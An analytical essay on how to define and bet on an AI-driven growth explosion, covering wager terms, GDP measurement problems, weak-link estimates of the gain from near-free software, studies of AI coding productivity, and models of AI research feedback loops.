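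In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer tried to define an economy without a growth explosion by offering to bet the blogger Scott Alexander $5,000 that the US economy would still be "normal" on 14 February 2029. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* lists his 17 conditions, all of which must hold for him to win. Real GDP must be between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level. Productivity must not have grown by more than 8% in any year or 20% over the three years. The other conditions set wide limits on employment, wages, inflation, share prices, profits and inequality. Alexander would accept only if the date moved to 2036, according to *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*.

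A 35% rise in output over three years is 10.5% a year, but deBoer would almost certainly lose on productivity (output per hour worked) first. If productivity rose by the permitted 20%, Americans would have to work 12.5% more hours for output to rise by 35%. The weakest condition, that no official "occupational category" lose half its jobs, has little to do with growth, and Kling points out in *AI and the Economy* that it could cover some tiny sub-category. Traders on Manifold gave that condition alone a 71% chance of holding, against 61% for the full set. DeBoer commented under Kling's post that he had struggled to find thresholds that a disaster unrelated to AI would not cross. Because he can lose in 17 ways, the result of the bet may reveal little about growth.

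| Sceptic and opponent | What the opponent needs | Deadline | Sceptic's stake against opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moll and Ho; MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen | US real GDP per person at least 15% above its earlier peak | End of 2033 | $240,000 against $60,000 |
| Sanders; Barnett | GWP or world energy use more than 30% above its earlier peak | 1 January 2043 | $4,000 against $1,000, in a share index fund |
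| Caplan; Barnett | GWP more than 30% above its earlier peak | 1 January 2043 | $2,000 against $500, in the same share index |
| Caplan; Karnofsky | GWP at least four times, or at most half, its 2024 level | End of 2044 | $5,000 against $1,000 |
| Yudkowsky; Christiano (proposed) | Four consecutive years of growth above 10% | Before 2045 | None agreed; Christiano gave a 25% chance |
| DeBoer; Alexander (offered) | At least one of 17 conditions fails | 14 February 2029 | $5,000 offered |

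### The United States or the world

Moll's bet covers one country with good statistics, while the growth claim is about the whole world. World growth is the average of countries' growth rates, weighted by their shares of output. If the United States has a share *s* and grows at rate *g*, and everyone else grows at rate *r*, then

world growth = *s* × *g* + (1 − *s*) × *r*.

A country's share of world output depends on the method of converting currencies. The United States has about 26% at market exchange rates and about 15% at purchasing-power weights. Purchasing-power weights value the same product equally everywhere, so a haircut in Delhi counts as much as one in New York, which raises the shares of poorer countries. China has about 17% at market rates and 20% at purchasing-power weights. The table assumes that all other countries grow at 3%.

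| | Market exchange rates | Purchasing-power weights |
|---|---|---|
| World growth if the US grows at 15% | 6.1% | 4.8% |
| World growth if the US and China both grow at 15% | 8.2% | 7.2% |
| US growth needed for world growth of 15% | 49% | 83% |

MacAskill's side could therefore win while world growth was still below 7%. An American boom would raise growth elsewhere through trade and technology, but GWP would not grow by 15% until the rest of the world was growing that fast too. Applying the odds from Moll's bet to GWP will therefore overstate the chance of a world explosion, and the earlier deadline makes the overstatement larger.

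National figures can also jump for reasons that have little to do with production. Ireland reported growth of about 26% for 2015, mainly because multinational companies had moved intellectual property there. AI companies own assets that are just as easy to move. Such transfers largely cancel out in GWP, which is one advantage of using it.

Moll's bet uses output per person, so population growth doesn't help either side. It also counts only humans as persons. Without that clause, if official statistics began including AI systems in the population, a country with 340 million people and a billion AIs would see its measured output per person fall by three-quarters, and the fast-growth side would lose even during a boom. Using total output makes the clause unnecessary and hardly affects the result, because world population grows by a little under 1% a year, so total growth of 15% is about 14%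 per person.

### The data series, the peak and the revisions

Moll's terms specify a single series, the quarterly figures for real GDP per person from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). Several annual series measure world growth. Manifold's *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%* accepts figures from the World Bank, the IMF, the UN or another highly credible institution, and resolves to yes if any of them shows the required growth, which gives the yes side several chances to win. The sources can easily differ, because the IMF's headline growth rate uses purchasing-power weights and the World Bank's uses market exchange rates.

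The series must also be in constant prices and at fixed exchange rates. Suppose the dollar lost 15% against every other currency while world output stayed the same as the year before. The 74% of output from outside the United States would be worth about 18% more in dollars, so GWP in current dollars would rise by 13%.

Moll's bet measures growth from the highest level reached at any time up to a year before the quarter in question. In the second quarter of 2021, US output was about 12% higher than a year earlier but only slightly above its level before the pandemic. After a deeper slump, a rebound could exceed 15% without AI. If output per person fell from 100 to 80 and then reached 105 a year later, it would have grown by 31% over the year, but growth under the bet would be 5%, measured from the earlier peak of 100.

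First estimates of GDP are partly guesswork, and BEA revises them as more data arrive. The bettors agreed that the fast-growth side wins as soon as any BEA release shows a qualifying quarter, and that revisions cannot reopen a settled bet. The exception is a release that shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, in which case they use BEA's third estimate for that quarter. This prevents disputes if, for example, a first estimate of 15.1% becomes 14.8% two months later.

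These rules slightly favour the fast-growth side. If a first estimate of 15.6% later dropped to 14%, MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen would keep their winnings. If a revision in 2032 raised growth for some quarter of 2031 from 14% to 16%, they would also win, because "any BEA release" includes revisions. Naming one edition of the data for each period would treat both sides equally.

The bettors also agreed that a neutral arbiter will decide the bet if BEA discontinues the series. They have not yet chosen the arbiter, and agreeing on one will be harder once the choice could determine who gets $100,000.

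A bet on the world economy needs different timing, because the usual GWP figures are annual. They compare the average of one year with the average of the year before, so they show an acceleration late. Suppose the world economy grows steadily at 3% a year until the end of 2029, then speeds up and is 15% larger in the last quarter of 2030 than a year earlier. A quarterly test like Moll's would show 15% growth, but the annual figure for 2030 would be only 10.4%. For the annual figure to reach 15%, output in the last quarter would have to be about 22.5% higher than a year before. If the acceleration began only in July 2030, reaching 15% would require output to grow by more than 15% in each of the last two quarters.

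"Before 2031" therefore leaves less time for growth than it appears to, and the data needed to check it will arrive after the deadline. On its usual calendar, the IMF will publish its first full estimate for 2030 in April 2031, when many countries' figures are still provisional, and a revised one in October. The World Bank normally publishes in the middle of the year. A bet that had to settle on 31 December 2030 would have no figure for 2030, its most important year.

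### What GDP misses and distorts

GDP counts what people pay for. If a free AI tutor replaces one who charged $3,000 a year, spending falls by $3,000 even if the pupil learns just as much. Statisticians can correct for this by recording a fall in the price of tutoring, but only if they treat the AI and the tutor as the same product. Moll and Imas accept that GDP may not fully measure what people gain from AI, so their prediction of modest growth is partly a prediction about what the statistics will record.

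GDP counts only final products, so most AI that one company sells to another is not counted separately. If a law firm spends $1 million on AI and sells $10 million of advice to households, GDP includes only the $10 million, because the price of the advice already covers the AI. AI activity can therefore grow enormously while GDP barely grows.

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimated how large the difference can be. They put US spending on AI computing at $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, a rise of 142%. They then adjusted for quality. For running finished models, they tracked the lowest price at which a customer could buy a given level of benchmark performance, allowing for the longer answers that newer models give. That price fell by about 94% a year. For training, they used estimates of how fast better algorithms reduce the computing needed for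 a given result. With both adjustments, AI output grew by more than 2,000% a year.

Official statisticians are far more cautious and, according to Korinek and McKelvey, regard even quality-adjusted price falls of 20–30% a year as exceptional. The two economists also warn that better benchmark scores may be worth less to users than their index implies. A user who can get the same answer at a sixteenth of the price doesn't benefit sixteen times as much unless she has many more questions to ask.

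Korinek and McKelvey's figures show how much a price index could affect a bet on growth. BEA measures growth at the old year's prices and at the new year's prices, then takes the geometric mean. Suppose it had treated all the AI computing in their estimate as final output, growing 21-fold in 2025 after adjustment for quality, while the rest of a roughly $30 trillion economy grew by 2%. Measured growth would have been about 5.4%, compared with about 2.4% without the quality adjustment. If spending on AI had been ten times as large in both years, the adjusted figure would have been about 34%, even with the rest of the economy still growing by 2%.

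That calculation overstates the effect, since most AI computing is not final output. It still shows that once the AI industry is large enough, a new official method for measuring AI could by itself push growth past 15%. A careful definition of a growth explosion has to specify whether such growth counts.

Phil Trammell, an economist at Stanford, described a distortion in the other direction in an interview with Epoch AI. Real GDP growth is an average of the growth in each product's output, weighted by spending on it. A new product has a small weight at first because few people can afford it. As its price falls, people buy so much more that its weight rises. Once they have nearly all they want, further price cuts no longer increase sales much, so its weight shrinks, as happened with food. If AI makes one product after another abundant, each could lose its weight just as its output soars, and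 most spending would go to things that are still hard to make.

Trammell thinks it would be "pretty weird" if this kept growth near today's rate indefinitely. But he finds it plausible that measured growth could stay fairly low for a while even after the world had begun to look remarkably different. That period could last long enough to decide a bet that ends in 2030.

He also argues that real GDP depends on the order of events. Two economies could begin and end in the same state but record different total growth if they invented the microwave and the smartphone in a different order, because each product would have a different weight while its output was growing fastest. This error can build up over many years, so it is a bigger problem for Karnofsky's bet, which compares 2044 with 2024, than for a one-year test.

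Caplan and Karnofsky tried to avoid such problems by agreeing to use GWP "conceptually, as opposed to officially". In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan promises to count production that official figures might leave out, such as goods that AI systems make in outer space and no human buys. Karnofsky wins if Caplan finds it plausible that GWP crossed either threshold.

This makes Caplan the judge of his own bet, as he admits. His first choice of substitute is the economist Alex Tabarrok, who sided with Moll in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*. Karnofsky evidently trusts Caplan, and a fourfold rise in output would be hard to deny. It would be much harder to judge whether growth in 2030 was "conceptually" 13% or 16%, so two strangers would do better to use an official series despite its flaws. A test of fast growth should also leave out the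 lower limit in Karnofsky's bet, which makes him the winner if output halves.

### Energy use as a second test

Barnett also wins his bet with Sanders if the world's consumption of primary energy, meaning energy before power stations convert it into electricity, rises more than 30% above its earlier peak. This is another way to avoid the flaws of GDP, because energy is a physical quantity that needs no price index, and the total would include energy used by factories whose output nobody sells.

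Richer countries use much more energy. *The Economics of the Global Energy Challenge* (2025) plots energy use per person against GDP per person in 2021 and finds the two closely linked across countries. But that link formed over many decades of building roads, houses and factories, so it is weak evidence of how energy use and output would change in a single year. If AI made existing factories and offices more productive, output could grow much faster than energy use. Data centres could also consume vast amounts of electricity before adding much to output.

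Energy use is a demanding test because the world already uses so much. It used 178,899 terawatt-hours in 2022, according to Manifold's *When will global energy consumption exceed 200 thousand TWh?*. Increasing that by 15% within a year would take about 26,800 more terawatt-hours, the output of about 3,100 large one-gigawatt power stations running continuously.

That number also depends on an accounting convention. The series counts each unit of solar, wind or nuclear electricity as roughly 2.5 units of energy, the amount of fuel a fossil power station would have burned to generate it. If all the new energy came from solar panels, about 1,200 gigawatts of average output would be enough. The terms of a bet on energy must therefore specify the conversion method, just as the terms of a bet on GWP must specify the weights.

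In late 2024, forecasters on Metaculus' *In what year will world energy consumption first exceed 130%* gave a median of 2082 for the first year in which consumption would exceed 130% of its level in every earlier year. The median comes from only 39 forecasts, but it suggests that energy data would rarely settle a bet before GWP did.

Letting a bettor win on energy use as well as economic growth would mainly add cases in which the two measures disagree, and the bettors would then argue about which one they had meant. Energy use is more useful as evidence for an arbiter. If official growth were 16% while energy use, freight and steel production had barely changed, the arbiter would have good reason to check whether the price index had changed.

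### A criterion for the growth claim

The IMF's figures at purchasing-power weights are the best choice for measuring world growth before 2031. They are the usual source for the statement that the world grows at about 3% a year, and they depend less on exchange rates than the alternatives. They give less weight to a boom confined to the United States, but such a boom would leave world growth far below 15% under either weighting. The October edition is better than the April one because more countries will have reported, and using only one edition removes the need for a rule about borderline results.

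The criterion should leave out the cause of the growth. Whether AI produced it is a separate claim, and a bettor about to lose could always attribute the growth to something else. To match the question Greenblatt answered, the two sides can replace 15% with 20%.

The claim is true if gross world product, adjusted for inflation, is at least 15% higher in any calendar year from 2027 to 2030 than in the highest earlier year. Both sides measure growth by the IMF's annual rate for the world, which weights countries by purchasing power, and chain these rates together to compare a year with an earlier peak. To judge each year, they take all the rates from the October edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* published the following year and ignore later revisions. If the IMF has not published that edition by 31 December, they use the World Bank's series for world GDP at constant prices and fixed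 exchange rates instead. If statistical offices change their price or quality adjustments for AI after 2026 and this decides the result, an arbiter both sides named in advance estimates growth under the old method. The arbiter also settles any other dispute. If neither institution has published a figure for 2030 by 31 December 2031, the arbiter decides whether growth more likely than not reached 15%.

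## Estimating the direct gain from near-free software

Suppose that by 2030 AI did all software engineering but was no better than today at anything else. Software would cost very little to make, so everyone could have far more of it. The direct gain is how much larger this would make the world economy, leaving aside any speed-up of AI research. It depends mainly on software's share of the economy and on how well more software can make up for a shortage of everything else.

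### The cost-share rule

Economists usually start from Hulten's theorem, which Charles Hulten published in 1978. When productivity in one activity rises by a small amount, total output rises by about that amount times the activity's share of the economy, *s*:

growth in output ≈ *s* × growth in the activity's productivity.

If software is 2% of the economy and engineers become 10% more productive, output rises by about 0.2%. A company that spent $2 of every $100 on software can now buy the same software for about $1.80 and spend the difference on something else. This estimate doesn't require knowing what the software is for, because companies buy software until another dollar's worth is worth only a dollar to them. The price therefore already reflects the value of a little more software.

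Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put software at around 2% of US GDP. They base this on the official category for publishers, which made up less than 1.7% of GDP in 2021. The category includes book and newspaper publishers but leaves out software engineers who work for banks or carmakers, because the statistics count their work under those industries.

Engineers' pay gives a rough check for the whole world. If 30 million engineers cost their employers an average of $60,000 a year, the total is $1.8 trillion, or about 1.6% of a world economy of roughly $115 trillion. The number of engineers and their average cost are both guesses, but the total would have to be about three times as large for the share to reach 5%.

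The rule becomes unreliable for large price changes because they also change the share. If software became a hundred times cheaper and companies bought three times as much, their spending on it would fall by 97%, and the next price cut would matter little. If they bought a thousand times as much, their spending would rise tenfold, and the next price cut would matter more than the first.

### Unlimited software in a weak-link economy

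The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this response. If σ is 0.5 and software becomes 10% cheaper relative to everything else, companies use about 5% more of it relative to everything else. As software gets cheaper, the share of spending that goes to it falls if σ is below one, stays the same if σ is one, and rises if σ is above one.

The economists Jones and Tonetti assume that σ is below one across the economy's tasks. This makes every task a weak link, meaning that production needs it however abundant the others are. An airline with perfect booking software still needs aircraft and pilots. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, yet its user is not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute.

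To find the gain from unlimited software, divide the economy into software, *S*, and everything else, *E*. Total output *Y* is given by

*Y*^ρ = *a* × *S*^ρ + *b* × *E*^ρ, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

and *a* and *b* are fixed weights. When σ is below one, ρ is negative.

In a competitive market, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which output rises when people use 1% more of that input. For software this share is *s* = *a* × (*S*/*Y*)^ρ, and for everything else it is 1 − *s* = *b* × (*E*/*Y*)^ρ.

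Now let *S* grow without limit while *E* stays the same. Because ρ is negative, *S*^ρ shrinks to zero and the software term disappears. The new level of output, *Y*′, satisfies

*Y*′^ρ = *b* × *E*^ρ = (1 − *s*) × *Y*^ρ.

Raising both sides to the power 1/ρ gives

*Y*′/*Y* = (1 − *s*)^(−σ/(1 − σ)).

With *s* = 2% and σ = 0.5, the exponent is −1, so output is multiplied by 1/0.98, or about 1.02. Unlimited free software would therefore give the economy a one-time gain of about 2%, after which growth would return to its old rate. At σ = 0.5, the formula has the same form as the limit in Amdahl's law, with a share of spending in place of a share of hours.

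Even very good AI would produce a finite amount of software. If it produces *n* times as much as before, output is multiplied by ((1 − *s*) + *s* × *n*^ρ)^(1/ρ). The table sets the share *s* at 2%, and its last column spreads the gain from unlimited software evenly over four years.

| σ | Gain from 100 times as much software | Gain from unlimited software | Extra growth per year over four years |
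|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.2 points |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.5 points |
| 0.7 | 4.1% | 4.8% | 1.2 points |
| 0.8 | 5.7% | 8.4% | 2.0 points |
| 0.9 | 7.5% | 20% | 4.7 points |
| 0.95 | 8.5% | 47% | 10.1 points |
| 1 | 9.6% | no limit | no limit |

At low values of σ, most of the gain comes from the first tenfold increase in software. With σ = 0.5, ten times as much software adds 1.8% to output, and a hundred times as much adds 2.0%. The step from 90% to 99% automation, on which Grilo thought he and Greenblatt differed most, could therefore add as little as 0.2% to GDP through this channel.

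At high values of σ, the largest gains require implausibly large amounts of software. For example, at σ = 0.9, a million times as much software would raise output by 15%, short of the 20% limit.

An economy that normally grows by 3% a year needs an extra 11.7% of output within one year to grow by 15%, and an extra 16.5% to grow by 20%. A hundredfold increase in software would not produce either gain at any σ up to one, even if its full effect arrived in a single year.

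This result depends on software's 2% share of the economy. If the share were 5%, unlimited software would add 5.3% to output at σ = 0.5. At σ = 1, a hundredfold increase in software would add 26%, enough for a growth explosion if it all came in one year. Spread over four years, it would add about 6 percentage points a year to growth.

### Which values of σ have evidence behind them

Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3, based partly on studies of how easily companies replace labour with capital (machines, buildings and software). They cite a review of these studies by Gechert and colleagues that finds an average of 0.3, as well as estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 by Young and 0.5 to 0.7 by Oberfield and Raval.

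Those studies don't measure σ itself. A company can replace workers with machines by giving machines whole tasks that people used to do, whereas σ describes how well more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat the estimates as upper limits. If they are right, the direct gain from unlimited software is at most about 5%, and more likely 1% or 2%.

They also look at computers, which have already become far cheaper. The share of US business income earned as a return on investment in computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s. It has since fallen to 3.0%, although computing power has kept growing very fast. If σ were above one, the share should have risen.

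But the fall is far too small for σ = 0.3 to be the whole explanation. Suppose computing power has grown a thousandfold relative to the rest of the economy since 2000. If people had kept using computers for the same tasks and σ were 0.3, the share would now be almost zero. The fall from 4.3% to 3.0% would instead imply a σ of about 0.95.

Jones and Tonetti's model can explain the difference because computers in the model keep taking over new tasks, which pushes their share of income back up. The same could happen with software. A σ of 0.3 may fit today's uses of software but understate what people would do with it after several years of very low prices. So we can't dismiss the lower rows of the table, although computers took decades to spread to so many tasks.

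### What cheaper coding has produced so far

Two studies from 2026 followed developers who began using AI, to see how much of the extra code became finished work.

The larger one is *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* by Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026). They combined public records from GitHub, where most open-source developers keep their code, with Microsoft's data on who used its AI tools, for a sample of more than 100,000 developers. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when undetected AI use was less common, and compared how the activity of the two changed.

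The table gives the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved bundle of changes, a pull request is a request for colleagues to accept changes into the project, and a release is a finished version for users.

| Tool | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types | +228% | +36% | +11% | +10% |
| Agents that work while the developer watches | +741% | +109% | +65% | +20% |

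Adding agents that work alone brings the total effect of all the tools to 180% more commits, but only 30% more releases.

Developers might adopt a tool when they are about to get busy, which would inflate these numbers. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison for two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect, and Docker, a tool for packaging software, was followed by 23% more commits. Even if the whole Docker effect were bias, most of the AI effect on commits would remain. The effect on releases is less certain because few developers publish releases often enough to be included.

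Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a weak-link model of software production, in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, using only the autocomplete results and assuming the same value at every stage. This estimate applies to steps within software engineering, so it can't simply replace σ for the whole economy.

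With the fitted values, autocomplete's 228% increase in code should raise releases by about 9%. Unlimited code would add only about 0.3 percentage points to that if people still did every later step. Agents have already raised releases by more than this, because they also help with the later steps. The automation claim requires AI to do more than 99% of the whole job, which would include nearly all the reviewing and releasing. The low elasticity is therefore a reason to expect automation to take longer, but it is little help in predicting what would happen to the economy afterwards.

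How much people use software after its release matters more for the direct gain. Apple's App Store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000 in mid-2026. Yet the total use of each month's new apps and extensions in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not rise on Apple's, Google's or Chrome's store. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

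The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and Demirer and colleagues can't tell which. Their data also leave out software that companies write for themselves or sell to other companies. But so far the data show no sign that consumers use much more software when more is available.

The other study covers a single company, where the chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

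Some of that rise might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among coworkers whose use stayed the same over those months. Their preferred estimate is 1.46 times as many pull requests at the April 2026 level of AI use. Two stricter methods gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

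The typical pull request became larger, so the company's engineers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests, and the share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%. The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but can't rule out slower damage.

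If pull requests are a fair measure of output, a 1.46-fold increase corresponds to an automated share of at most 32%. He and colleagues regard their result as an upper bound for the industry, because the company was enthusiastic about AI, placed no limit on spending and had many new projects. In code from before 2022, the gain was only 12%, which they could not distinguish from zero.

Other data suggest an even smaller effect. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written code and ran it on more than 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. They estimate that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States but has raised developers' code contributions by only 3.6%.

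The most favourable of these figures for finished software is the 30% rise in releases. If every engineer in the world produced 30% more software of the same value, world output would rise by about 0.5%. This estimate is a poor guide to 2030, because the developers measured had all adopted their tools by the end of 2025 and AI has improved since. It does show that a forecast based on finished products is much smaller than one based on lines of code.

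### How large the other effects would have to be

The formula already accounts, through σ, for the simplest objection to a 2% gain, which is that demand for software would soar once it was almost free. At σ = 1, demand grows just fast enough to keep total spending on software constant. The world would then need about 250 times as much software within one year for growth to reach 15%, and nearly four billion times as much to sustain that rate for four years.

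The objection is much stronger if σ is above one. At σ = 2, about 15 times as much software would be enough to produce one year of 15% growth. Software's share of spending would rise from 2% to about 7%, so further increases in software would add more to growth. Anyone who expects a growth explosion from software alone should therefore expect people to spend a growing share of their income on software as it gets cheaper. Use of new apps has been flat and computers' share of income has been falling, which both count against this.

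New products are harder to assess because Jones and Tonetti's model mostly leaves them out. The model has a fixed set of tasks, and inventions are better ways of doing them. A tractor, for example, is a new way to till the soil. If the model allowed new tasks, each would be another weak link and could lower output. Jones and Tonetti considered a version in which people value variety and new products add to output, but left it for later work.

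New products would have to add about $13 trillion to world output in one year to produce 15% growth by themselves. That is nearly half the size of the US economy, and spending that shifted from older products would not count toward it. Software products can spread quickly, but people would need the time and money to use them.

Better software could also make other industries more productive. The cost-share rule covers the ordinary benefits, because a carmaker's spending on software reflects what the software is worth to it. But the rule could miss large improvements, such as software that lets a factory run with half its machines. A growth explosion would require productivity outside software to rise by about 12% in one year, on top of normal growth.

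In Jones and Tonetti's data, productivity in US private business, meaning output for a given amount of labour and capital, grew by an average of 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023. Cheap software would have to produce about nine years of that growth in one year. Productivity in computer and electronics manufacturing grew by 12.8% a year from 1987 to 2017, so the rest of the economy would have to improve about as fast as one of the fastest-improving industries on record. Better software alone seems unlikely to make farms, hospitals and building sites improve that quickly.

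Automation would also free engineers for other work, which the formula for unlimited software leaves out because it holds everything else fixed. If all the labour and capital now used for software moved elsewhere and were just as productive there, output would rise by a factor of (1 − *s*)^(−1/(1 − σ)). With a 2% share and σ = 0.5, the total gain would double to about 4%, or one extra point of growth a year if spread over four years.

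Freed engineers alone could cause a growth explosion only if they produced almost six times as much value in their new jobs as in their old ones. A few might, if they started important companies. The gain from freed engineers also can't be large if demand for software booms. At σ = 1, for example, spending on software stays the same, and the industry releases no labour or capital.

Explosive growth could come from several effects combined. If higher demand, new products and better methods in other industries each added 4% to output in the same year, the economy would grow by almost 16%. But each gain would exceed three years of normal US productivity growth, and all three would have to coincide.

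People who expect much faster growth usually expect AI to automate far more than software. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts largely to how seriously economists take weak links. In Jones's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% by 2040. The blogger Bayesian Investor, replying to Jones in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones does.

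Jones and Tonetti give an example of wider automation in which AI does all the work a person could do remotely at a computer. They take this to be half of all paid labour and a third of GDP. Unlimited output of that work would raise GDP by just under a fifth at σ = 0.3 and by half at σ = 0.5. If the larger gain were spread evenly over four years, an economy that normally grows at 3% a year would grow at about 14% a year.

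## Estimating the indirect gain through faster AI research

Automating software engineering could also bring forward wider automation, such as AI that does all remote work, because software engineers help build AI.

The argument for a growth explosion therefore depends on a feedback loop. AI that does nearly all software engineering would speed up AI research, and faster research would produce better AI, which would speed up research further. After some rounds of this, AI would be able to do most of the work that people do at a computer, and output would soar. The mathematician I. J. Good described this feedback loop in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion".

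Each step needs something that automated engineering doesn't provide. AI research speeds up a lot only if it is held back by engineering rather than by a shortage of computing power or good research ideas. The speed-up reinforces itself only if better AI adds to research faster than discoveries become harder to make. Economic growth then speeds up only if the new systems also get better at work other than AI research.

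Automated engineering alone may not speed up AI research much. Suppose engineering takes half of a research team's hours and AI does 99% of it. People still do 50.5% of the original work, so the team can work at most twice as fast. If AI did only 90% of the engineering, the limit would be 1.8 times the original speed.

Research also uses a lot of computing. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training AI models. If labour counts for a third of research effort and computing for the rest, doubling labour alone multiplies research effort by 2^(1/3), an increase of 26%. That would help an AI company but barely affect the world economy, so explosive growth has to come from the feedback in which better AI speeds up further AI research.

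### When AI progress speeds up by itself

Cunningham and colleagues' model starts from algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which doubles when researchers find a way to train an equally good AI model with half the computation. The time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has since fallen about 700-fold.

An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. The model needs these elasticities:

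- *d*, the effect of algorithmic efficiency on the speed of further discoveries. It is low if researchers have already made the easy ones.
- *c*, the effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI's capabilities.
- *u*, the effect of AI's capabilities on the speed of further discoveries.

A self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without extra people or computers, occurs if

*d* + *u* × *c* > 1.

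The product *u* × *c* measures the strength of the feedback loop in which better algorithms improve AI and better AI improves algorithms. The threshold is one because growth is measured as a percentage. If *A* doubles and discoveries then add to it twice as fast, its percentage growth rate stays the same. The rate rises only if discoveries add to *A* more than twice as fast.

Full automation doesn't guarantee this. Suppose AI does all AI research on a fixed stock of computers, so that doubling *A* lets a company run twice as many AI researchers. Some of them duplicate each other's work, and the remaining discoveries are harder, so the speed of discovery rises by only 62%. The growth rate of *A* is then 1.62/2, or 81%, of what it was, and the next doubling takes 23% longer than the last. The growth rate would jump when the AI researchers started work and then fall.

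Forecasts of automation and forecasts of acceleration can differ widely without contradicting each other, because an AI could build its successor unaided and still take as long as people do. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. In August 2025, METR asked forecasters whether growth in "effective compute", which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median expert gave that a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave it 8%.

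An acceleration can also be temporary. If training a model has two equally costly parts and AI improves only one of them, AI can at most halve the cost of training, by making that part free. Further progress then depends entirely on the other part. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind because AI will help with some parts of AI research more than others.

### How strong the feedback is now

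To apply the model to data, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, experiments and the computing that runs AI researchers into one quantity, research effort. The condition becomes

return to research × *e* × *c* > 1,

where *e* is the effect of AI's capabilities on research effort. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They estimate that both tripled each year, which makes the return 1.

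This estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research institute Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, to measure capabilities. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points must at least triple research effort, so each point must raise it by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

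They estimate the actual rise at about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold speed-up from using AI, which is about 9% per point, compounded. Meeting the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold rise over the same 16 points.

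Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their own speed. The engineers were also describing a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. In addition, a fourfold increase in labour doesn't quadruple research effort if computing stays the same. With labour at a third of the total, effort would rise by a factor of 1.6, or only 3% per point.

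However, the estimate averages over more than a year in which AI became much more useful. If the engineers were right about the fourfold speed-up, and the first 8 points had made them only 10% faster, the last 8 would have made them 3.6 times as fast, which is above the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger, and they don't rule out that it will soon become self-sustaining.

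The threshold is about as uncertain as the estimate. Published figures for the growth of algorithmic efficiency in frontier models range from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year. If research effort triples each year, the threshold rises to 18% per point with 2.5-fold growth and falls to 7% with tenfold growth. The 9% estimate would already exceed the 7% threshold.

Data on spending would be better evidence than surveys. Older studies of AI models imply that one more point on the index is worth as much as 15–30% more AI researchers of the same quality. How much those extra researchers add depends on the share of research spending that goes on running them. Even if a point is worth 30% more researchers, the loop could sustain itself only if that share exceeded about half. AI companies don't publish the share, so forecasters can't check how far it is from half.

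### Returns to research after full automation

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) expect that once AI can do all AI research, companies will run far more AI researchers than the number of human researchers they now employ. They think progress would then probably keep accelerating, even with no new computers.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) makes the case again. Its 22 authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. They also include Eth and Davidson, so the paper is not an independent check on the earlier one.

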